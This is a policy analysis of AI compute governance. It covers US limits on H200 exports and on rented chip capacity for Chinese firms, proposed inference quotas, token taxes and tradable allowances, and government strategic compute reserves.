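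According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large imports to the mainland. The article also reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each and that intermediaries had brought in small quantities. Direct deliveries therefore came to tens of thousands of chips, against a US ceiling of about 850,000.

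Beijing had told companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, but the city can't power them. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need 750 megawatts, not counting cooling. Hong Kong's data centres have about 581 megawatts in total, and a new cluster meant to ease the shortage will not open until 2029.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended in October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. That is about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of the Hong Kong stockpile. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

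The shortage raised prices. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. When one class of chip is restricted, buyers turn to the best chip that is still allowed. Trump seems content with that. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes him calling the sale of chips below the controlled level "a good thing, not a bad thing".

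### Chinese chips as a substitute

Beijing limited H200 imports partly to protect the market for Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reviews each purchase individually, much as BIS reviews each export. The government had already barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, and regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

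Critics of export controls have long argued that the controls push China to develop its own chips, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American ones. The H200 rule partly tested that argument and gave it little support. Washington offered the chips, but Beijing turned most of them away to preserve demand for Huawei's. However, the H200 was an ageing chip, and Washington could withdraw the export licences at any time. Beijing might have found a steady supply of newer chips harder to refuse.

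China is still far from replacing Nvidia. Huawei could make about 750,000 AI chips in 2026. CNAS's estimates imply that one of its main chips, the 910C, has about three-quarters of the H200's total processing performance, so Huawei's output would equal perhaps 570,000 H200s in computing power. All of China's AI companies would share that supply. In a leaked transcript that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had been allocated 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years.

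Chinese chips have made more progress in inference than in training. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei hardware, so it went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei chips to run finished models. Beijing's import policy also treats the two uses differently. According to a July report in The Information, cited by CNA, officials told companies they could get limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000.

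US controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but also restricted the memory and manufacturing equipment Huawei needs to serve them. SemiAnalysis, whose forecast CNAS used, expected memory shortages to limit Huawei to 300,000 910C chips in 2026, while Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer model. If China overcomes its memory shortage, a US quota on chips will matter much less.

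### A cap on rented capacity

A company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) cites Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to limit such rentals, which took effect three days later.

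Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. These are Macau and 22 countries on a US list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

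Training a model the size of Grok 4 on 750 H100s would take about 32 years if the chips sustained a third of their rated speed. A Chinese company could still use them for experiments or to serve a modest number of customers. It could also run them all year, since a TPP limit does not restrict the total work they do.

Lawyers' summaries point to two readings of the threshold. National Law Review (2026) describes it as applying to access for "a company", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that restricted "companies" receive at a data centre, which suggests that BIS combines their access. If 20 unrelated Chinese firms each rented 500 H100s from the same operator, none would reach the limit on the first reading, but on the second the operator would be providing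 10,000 H100s, more than 13 times the limit.

Operators cannot get around the threshold by dividing a cluster among several buildings, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as if they were one. The rule should work better against training than against inference. The chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, so the sites have to be linked. Requests to a finished model are independent of each other, so a Chinese company could spread them across unlinked sites in Malaysia, Brazil and Norway and keep its rentals at each site below the limit.

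The restriction also covers some indirect arrangements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter may need a licence if a data centre's customer, though from an unrestricted country, trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. An Indian start-up that sells its model to a Chinese retailer could therefore create a problem for the data centre it rents from and for the company that sold the centre its chips.

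Under a BIS exemption, a data centre may provide any amount of capacity for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts to show to users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. The capacity must serve no other purpose, and systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exemption lets Chinese social media and shopping companies continue much of their overseas business. But the same chips could usually run a chatbot, so BIS would need to know what they are being used for.

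The obligations apply to data-centre operators as well as exporters. An operator that already provides more than the threshold must get a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue. If a centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use could require a licence. The limit on rentals also applies to American operators abroad.

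The limit is much stricter than the one Nvidia had been asking for. Earlier in November the company told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 100,000 H100s could have met that condition while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese customers.

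BIS also brought back licensing for some countries that the Diffusion Rule would have capped. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies. None of these countries has a numerical allocation, so they face no fixed ceiling but can no longer plan around a known number. BIS decides case by case, and for the first five countries it considers national security, the country's own export controls and how well the country cooperates on enforcement.

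US officials had also drafted a rule in 2026 that would have tied large chip exports to investment in the United States. National Law Review's list of the November rule's terms includes no such condition. BIS could still ask for investment informally when it decides on a licence, which would be harder for a buyer to predict or challenge than a published requirement.

### The dispute over legal authority

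BIS may not have the power to regulate rentals. US export law covers goods, software and technology, and a cloud customer receives none of these when it sends work to someone else's chips. BIS itself said in earlier guidance, quoted by WilmerHale, that a provider of computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS now bases its authority on the hardware, treating a data centre's switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer of the chips within the country, even if they never leave their racks. The law allows it to license such transfers. Its case looks fairly strong for new shipments, because it has long attached conditions to how buyers use the chips they import. It is more doubtful that BIS has authority over a foreign operator that bought its chips legally years ago and is now only taking on a new customer.

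Congress has considered giving BIS this power explicitly. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access, but it has not become law. Opponents of the new rule could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that it lacked the authority. BIS could reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they already have. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement among agencies.

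BIS also maintains that an older restriction on exports "for" Chinese companies always required a licence when a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. Companies that understood the restriction differently may already have broken it, and BIS has advised them to report themselves. Few foreign operators are likely to challenge either claim in court while they depend on BIS to approve their next shipment of chips.

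### Quotas that one supplier can rewrite

The United States can impose these limits alone because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American designs or technology, and it can change the limits just as easily. BIS could issue the H200 rule without asking for public comment. CNAS describes the 50% ceiling as a statement of current policy and says officials can exceed it whenever they like. IAPS notes that no law stops them from extending the same treatment to Blackwell chips. A data centre can take several years to build, and the rules can change in that time. An operator in Malaysia that began planning in early 2025 has since faced a national cap, then no cap, and then a licence requirement and a limit on Chinese customers.

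This uncertainty encourages buyers to find other suppliers, and it makes quotas useful in negotiations. BIS issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Chinese officials had warned the previous week that further restrictions would disrupt global supply chains. It also quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China". If Washington is willing to trade its limits for concessions on other matters, Beijing has little reason to plan around the current quota, because it has good reason to expect another change soon.

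China had no part in setting the limits and gets nothing in return for observing them, so US officials have to rely on exporters and third countries to enforce them. The Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions or blacklist companies if governments tolerate evasion. Such pressure may have some effect. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. But Malaysia can report only on data centres within its borders, and Washington has no comparable way to make China report on data centres in China.

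## Inference quotas and tradable allowances

The American rules limit the chips that foreign customers can buy or rent, while an inference quota would limit how much work those customers do with the chips. No state appears to have proposed one. Legislators have come closer to taxing the use of AI, and researchers have published a few designs for limiting it. The most detailed is *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi's plan for permits modelled on carbon markets.

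### Why limit the running of models

Most rules that use compute to decide which AI models to regulate count only training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with a revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice. None of the three attaches obligations to inference. Leaving inference out made sense while training compute largely determined what a model could do.

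Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a model work longer on each problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb: a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and then spends 10,000 times the usual compute on each request:

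24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8.

The model would perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, well above the threshold. The rule is rough, and Ord notes that many techniques stop helping after a certain point and that extra inference helps most on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

The number of copies of a model that a state can run also matters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, cited by Ord, estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model can run "millions" of copies of it once training ends. A state with few chips could apply even an excellent model to only a handful of problems, whereas one with many chips could use it for weapons design, cyberattacks and factory planning at once. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that US export controls aimed to stop China from training frontier models, but that competition increasingly depends on running them.

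Regulators have had good reasons to focus on training rather than inference. A training threshold applies to a model, but an inference threshold, as Ord points out, depends on how somebody uses the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that counting all compute would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because regulators would have to learn what the compute was for. An inference quota would also restrict much harmless work. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the scale of training but preserve access to today's AI applications.

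### What a quota would count

| Unit | Who could measure it now | How to do more within the same quota |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | AI providers, from billing records | Use larger models, or put more text in each token |
| FLOP | Operators, from model size and tokens | Use better algorithms |
| Chip-hours | Data-centre operators | Use newer chips or better algorithms |
| Electricity | Utilities, at the site's meter | Use chips, cooling or algorithms that need less power |

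Tokens would be the easiest unit to start with for measuring inference quotas. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service all report a token count for every request. Providers also cap how many tokens a customer may use per minute or per day, so private inference quotas already exist.

But tokens vary widely in price and in the computing they require. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records prices from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens, a 15,000-fold range. Some of that range is profit margin, but the computing differs too. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token depending on the size of the model, a 20-fold range. Under a token quota, companies would have a reason to use their largest model for every job. They could also lower their token count by changing how their software divides text into tokens. Bloomberg Government's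 *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported in May 2026 that governments were struggling with this problem of definition.

FLOP measure computation directly, so regulators can use them to compare inference with training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that a 750-token exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 2.5 billion requests a day, OpenAI's reported volume in 2025, that comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, or one and a half times the computation used to train Grok 4. The true figure is probably much higher, because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. To check such an estimate, a regulator would need to know the size of each model, which companies often keep secret.

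Chip-hours are simpler to count, but newer chips do far more inference per hour, and converting them into H100-equivalents only partly corrects for that.

Electricity is the hardest of the four to hide, since a large site needs a grid connection or its own power plant. But the meter records electricity used for training and cooling along with inference, and none of the providers Ansari surveyed measures energy per request. One megawatt-hour could produce from 500 million to 10 billion tokens, based on the figures in *Photons = Tokens*.

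Tokens weighted by model size might work as the unit for a domestic quota, because a national regulator can demand a company's billing records. A quota between states would depend less on the other side's honesty if it were measured in chip-hours or electricity. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

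### How a fixed quota loosens

A quota fixed in FLOP would allow more work every year because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that price fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms.

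If the computing power needed for a task fell by two-thirds every year, a quota that allowed 100 tasks in its first year would allow 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. To keep the number at 100, a regulator would have to cut the quota by two-thirds every year.

The size of the cuts would be hard to agree on. For the science test, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, so after three years the same quota might allow anywhere from four to 300 times as much work. The threefold figure also covers only models that improved on the best available combination of price and score. Across all the openly available models in the science sample, Gundlach and colleagues found no clear improvement after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

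A quota on tokens could loosen at a very different rate from a quota on spending. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold in eight months, but the cost fell only threefold because the newer model had a higher price per token.

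Market prices are a poor guide to how fast a quota would loosen. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Silicon Data's index of what customers pay for tokens fell from $2.07 per million in late May 2026 to less than $1 in October. Part of the drop came from price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and part from customers switching to cheaper models. AI agents also reuse a lot of stored text, which providers bill at a discount. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) notes that chip rents rose during the year while token prices fell. A regulator who adjusted a FLOP quota by the token price would have counted price cuts made to compete for customers as technical progress.

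By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. A fixed FLOP quota would therefore allow more routine work over time but less work at the frontier. That might suit a government that worries mainly about the most advanced systems, but the quota would restrict its own researchers first.

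A tight quota would probably also become less restrictive sooner than a loose one, as companies learned to run their models with less computing power. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that US chip controls pushed DeepSeek to find cheaper ways to train and run its models. Companies short of inference allowances would have the same incentive.

### Taxes and speed limits

The closest any legislature has come to rationing inference is a bill to tax it. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in the House on 6 August, would tax large AI companies to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. Companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, a backer of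 the bill said the revenue-based option is meant to stop companies from lowering their tax by redefining a token.

The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a flat levy of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reported in May. A 50-cent levy would have added about 25% to the average bill at that month's peak price, and more than 50% by October. For the cheapest model in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, it would have been 50 times the price. Cuban would exempt open-source models and inference on personal devices, so a heavy levy would also push customers towards untaxed models.

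A tax adds a known cost and lets buyers decide how much AI to use, while a quota fixes the amount and lets the price adjust. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, favour a surcharge at the point of sale, mainly to protect tax revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax can't both slow AI much and raise a lot of money, because it raises money only if people keep using AI. The House bill's tax of 2% or 3% would hardly reduce use.

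Governments have also restricted who may use a model. The Los Angeles Times article *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reported in July that the US government had just lifted limits on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Those limits did not cap how much an approved customer could use.

A more direct limit comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sets out his plan to prohibit any AI system that runs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, alongside a ceiling on training. At the H100's rated speed:

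10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = about 50,000 H100s.

Keep the Future Human proposes limiting the computing speed of each system of connected models and software, because Aguirre's aim is to prevent a runaway superintelligence. An international agency would enforce the limit and could lower it as algorithms improved. Member states would restrict exports of advanced chips to non-members. A company with 700,000 H100s could run 14 separate systems at the maximum speed, so total inference could keep growing. Inspectors would have to decide whether those systems were really separate.

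### How companies would trade allowances

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Bornstein and Bedi, proposes that a governing body give every large AI company a free yearly allowance of power for inference. A company that used less than its allowance could sell the rest or save it for a later year, and one that exceeded its allowance would pay a heavy penalty. Training would be exempt, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on it would harm research. They want the scheme to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help small companies and academics compete.

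Each company's allocation follows a formula from carbon markets:

A = O × B × C.

O is the company's output. In a carbon market that might be tonnes of steel, and here it is the number of FLOP the company uses. B is a benchmark for efficiency, the power that a good operator needs per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish violations. The amount of inference that the company can run then depends on E, the power it actually uses per FLOP:

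F = A ÷ E.

In an invented example, two companies each produce 100 units of computing, and the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy per unit of computing. Each gets an allowance of 90 units of energy. A company that needs only 0.75 units of energy per unit of computing could run 120 units of computing, leaving 20 to spare. One that needs 1.2 could run only 75, so it would have to buy allowances, improve its equipment or serve fewer customers. The paper expresses allowances in megawatts, but a yearly limit would have to be in megawatt-hours, since a megawatt is a rate of use.

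Bornstein and Bedi then model how much inference a company would choose to run. Using x units leaves a loss of 1/xᵏ from imperfect performance, where k determines how quickly more computing reduces that loss. Each unit costs a to run. Without trading, the company does best at:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With trading, it can also buy or sell units at a price b. Each unit that it uses is now one that it had to buy or could have sold, so the full cost is a + b:

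x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls by 29%, from √(1/0.01) = 10 units to √(1/0.02) ≈ 7.1. A company with an allowance of 10 units would sell 2.9, and one with an allowance of 5 would buy 2.1, so both would use 7.1.

### Why the scheme does not fix the total

In this model, the number of allowances has no effect on how much inference companies run. Inference falls only because of the price b, which Bornstein and Bedi assume rather than derive from supply and demand. If every company were identical and held allowances for 10 units, all of them would want to sell 2.9 and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and each company would go back to using 10 units.

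For identical companies, the price that balances the market is:

b = k/F^(k+1) − a.

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the allowance price is zero at 10 units per company, 0.01 at 7.1 units and 0.03 at 5 units. Bornstein and Bedi call their reduction provable, but it occurs only if a regulator first makes allowances scarce. Their finding that some companies would end up better off also depends on other companies being short of allowances.

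The allocation formula makes scarcity hard to maintain. If all companies doubled their inference, the regulator would hand out twice as many allowances. The regulator could base allocations on an average of past years, as the EU does for carbon, so that they lagged behind growth. But companies would then gain future allowances by running more inference now, which would weaken their reason to economise.

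Measuring output in FLOP creates another problem. A steelmaker that burns less coal per tonne of steel keeps its allocation because its steel output hasn't changed. An AI company that learns to answer the same questions with a third of the FLOP would appear to have cut its output, so its allocation would shrink. The scheme rewards efficient chips and cooling but penalises the better algorithms that Bornstein and Bedi also want to encourage. Regulators could avoid this by counting answers or completed tasks, but they would have to decide how many simple questions equal one long piece of research.

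Under carbon cap-and-trade, the regulator sets a limit on total emissions that companies can't increase by growing. Under a looser credit programme, companies earn credits for staying below a baseline, and total emissions can rise as new companies join. The AI scheme as written is closer to a credit programme. A regulator could cap the total by multiplying every company's allocation by the same factor, so that the allocations add up to a chosen limit.

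Carbon markets also offer a simpler formula, called grandfathering, which gives each company allowances for a shrinking fraction of its past emissions. Applied to AI, it would hold down total use, but it would give a permanent advantage to today's largest companies, or to the United States, because it rewards whoever used the most before the scheme began.

### Two states trading inference

In a hypothetical example of allowance trading under a fixed total, two states, North and South, agree to limit their combined inference to 1,000 allowances a year. Each allowance permits 10²⁵ FLOP, about what 480 H100s perform in a year at a third of their rated speed. Before the agreement, North used the equivalent of 900 allowances a year and South used 300.

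If both respond to prices as companies do in Bornstein and Bedi's model with k = 1, the full cost of a unit would have to rise by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44, to reduce the total from 1,200 to 1,000. Running one allowance's worth of chips costs about $10.5 million at $2.50 per H100-hour, so an allowance would sell for 44% of that, or $4.6 million.

| How the treaty divides allowances | North's share | South's share | Trade | Use after trade |
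|---|---|---|---|---|
| By past use | 750 | 250 | None | North 750, South 250 |
| Equally | 500 | 500 | South sells 250 for $1.2 billion | North 750, South 250 |
| By population, if South has 70% of the people | 300 | 700 | South sells 450 for $2.1 billion | North 750, South 250 |

Who pays depends on the initial shares, but North runs three times as much AI as South whatever those shares are. South might accept an equal division because of the yearly income from selling allowances. If it wanted equal shares for its security, it would have to refuse to sell.

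South could also save its spare allowances. If it banked 250 a year for four years, it could use 1,500 in the fifth, six times its usual amount and more than the treaty's yearly limit for both states. It would need about 720,000 H100s to do so, but because the quota covers only inference, it could own those chips openly for training and switch them to inference when it wanted. If efficiency tripled each year, each saved FLOP would also do three times as much ordinary work a year later. Making allowances expire after a year would prevent such a build-up, but it would encourage both states to use up their quotas at the end of each year.

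Companies could also move inference to a country outside the agreement. Carbon markets often include free allowances to discourage factories from leaving, and Bornstein and Bedi propose the same remedy for what they call "AI leakage". Inference is much easier to move than a steelworks. If North's companies sent 200 units of work to data centres in a third country, demand inside the agreement would fall to 1,000 units, the amount the treaty allows. Allowances would become worthless, and total inference would return to 1,200 units.

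Free allowances would help only if companies lost them when they moved. Members could instead count all inference by their own companies, wherever the chips are, much as the US limit of 12 million TPP counts capacity by the customer's headquarters. However, Ansari found that cloud providers record which region received or routed a request, which does not prove where it ran. Members could also deny advanced chips to countries outside the agreement, as Aguirre suggests, but this would work only while those countries had no other supplier.

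### Why carbon is easier to trade

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate whoever emits it, so trading can make emission cuts cheaper without making them less effective. The effect of compute on security, however, depends on who holds it. If a hospital network in South sells 10 allowances to North's air force, total inference stays the same but South is less safe.

A state might also buy allowances just to keep a military rival from using them. This could hold back the rival's economy or defences, and the richer state could afford to do it for longer. In a carbon market, by contrast, buying permits and leaving them unused reduces pollution.

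The treaty could bar armed forces, intelligence agencies and their main contractors from buying allowances. They could still send requests to a commercial provider that had bought some, so the provider would have to know who its customers were and what they were doing. This would reintroduce the intrusive monitoring that makes inference harder to regulate than training. A smaller pool of buyers would also lower the price South received.

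Another option is to give each state a fixed military share that it can't sell or add to. North and South might each have 50 military allowances and trade the other 900 freely. This would preserve formal military parity while keeping most of the savings from trade. But the limit would be hard to verify, because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and neither state would willingly show inspectors its military requests. In a crisis, North could also turn its much larger civilian capacity to military work within days.

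A limit on each state's final use would avoid the need to separate civilian from military work. Suppose the treaty divided the allowances equally but barred either state from using more than 600. North could buy only 100. South would keep 400 but would want to use only 300 even if allowances were free, so 100 would go unused and total inference would fall to 900. South would also have more to sell than North could buy. Unless South's government controlled all the sales, the price would probably collapse, wiping out the $1.2 billion a year that had made the treaty attractive.

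## Strategic reserves and reserve ratios

A reserve lets a government use more compute in a war, a disaster or an embargo, unlike a quota, which limits use in ordinary times. The government can buy its own chips, or sign contracts that let it take over commercial ones in an emergency. It could also order companies to keep part of their capacity available, as central banks make commercial banks hold back part of their deposits. The Trump administration has asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for government-owned data centres, and federal agencies have rehearsed a small call-up scheme for scientific computing. No government appears to have proposed a compulsory reserve ratio for compute.

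### Chips the government owns

US intelligence agencies were already short of modern chips when OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress for "strategic compute" on 26 May 2026. Four days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy chips for the agencies. According to the story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, the agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, in data centres cut off from the public internet. The government had not paid for enough sites with the power and liquid cooling that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips need, so the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) struggled to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT.

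Lehane defined strategic compute as "a dedicated, ready supply" of chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical staff. He argued that models improve within months while new computing sites take much longer to build, so the government has to secure capacity before it needs it. The agencies' troubles support his argument, because even with funding they would face a long wait. A provider can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre to classified work. But Lehane did not say how many chips the government should hold, what they would cost or who would decide when to use them. OpenAI also had a more immediate interest than general sales. Its newest models needed Grace Blackwell chips, while Anthropic's Mythos, which the NSA was already using, could run on older ones.

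For a larger plan, the "AI Arsenal", the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion in the 2027 budget to build hardened data centres for top-secret work and fill them with GPUs, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings. At that price, the Pentagon could buy about 590,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than New Carlisle holds, though secure buildings would probably cost more.

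Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the Arsenal would have three sizes of site. National centres of at least 100 megawatts would train models on classified data, and regional centres of at least 10 megawatts would adapt those models to particular theatres. Portable units of up to 1 megawatt would travel with the troops. At about 2 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, the smallest national centre would run about 50,000 H100s and the largest portable unit about 500.

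The spy agencies and the Pentagon want these chips for daily work and would not leave them idle, so they would have extra capacity in a crisis only if they put some of that work aside.

### What Congress has done with the requests

The administration sought the Pentagon's money outside the regular defence budget, in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that $46 billion of the package was for government-owned AI infrastructure, which presumably includes the AI Arsenal. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that a $4.2 billion line for "sovereign" AI infrastructure had received nothing in the two previous years and depended entirely on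 reconciliation.

By December the package looked unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, had said that it "is not going to happen", though he thought a bill of around $100 billion might pass (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). Russell Vought, the White House budget director, then acknowledged that the package would probably fail and said he was looking at "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

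In November, senators proposed a regular 2027 budget that keeps nearly $69 billion of the request, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. MeriTalk lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the beneficiaries, but not AI data centres. The budget is still only a committee proposal. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

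The Senate Appropriations Committee also objects to one-time funding in general. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that stopgap laws do not extend such funding, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous package almost a year after Congress passed it. The objection is especially strong for compute, because a government that bought chips with one-time money would have to find the money again in about four years, when the chips became outdated.

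The intelligence agencies' $9 billion is harder to track because most of their budget is secret. In May the administration was moving $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner, but it needed Congress to approve the rest. The House intelligence committee has since backed more investment in AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. It did so in an authorisation bill, which sets policy but does not provide money. Congress has not publicly approved the $9 billion.

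The US military and intelligence agencies may get modern chips sooner by renting them. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run CoreWeave's commercial AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret work. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence policy bill would have the Pentagon draw up a roadmap for private data centres on military bases.

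### Commercial capacity on call

The United States has called up computing power for an emergency once, and participation was voluntary. In March 2020, government laboratories, universities and technology companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers access to supercomputers. According to NITRD's 2021 blueprint for a permanent reserve, the consortium had 43 members with a combined speed of more than 600 petaflops (600 × 10¹⁵ operations a second). Members reviewed over 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, on topics from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies.

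Supercomputer ratings are usually based on 64-bit arithmetic, and an H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. By that measure, the whole consortium had the computing power of about 9,000 H100s.

The members had a working system within a week because they borrowed the National Science Foundation's process for reviewing proposals. But they had no formal agreements with one another, so they could support only open, publishable research. That ruled out companies' confidential work on treatments and would have ruled out most security work. The machines were already busy before the pandemic, so other scientists had to wait while the virus projects ran.

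NITRD proposed settling such matters in advance. A programme office costing $2 million a year would sign agreements with the owners of computers, define what counts as an emergency and hold at least one exercise a year. A software platform to connect the machines would cost another $2 million a year. NITRD allowed 20% of an agency's annual spending on computing for the machines.

This 20% is the nearest thing to a reserve ratio in US policy, but NITRD meant it as an incentive. In an invented example, a laboratory needs 10,000 chips and the government pays for 12,000. The laboratory could use the extra 2,000 for its own work in normal times. In return, the government could call on a much larger part of the machine in an emergency, perhaps 6,000 chips.

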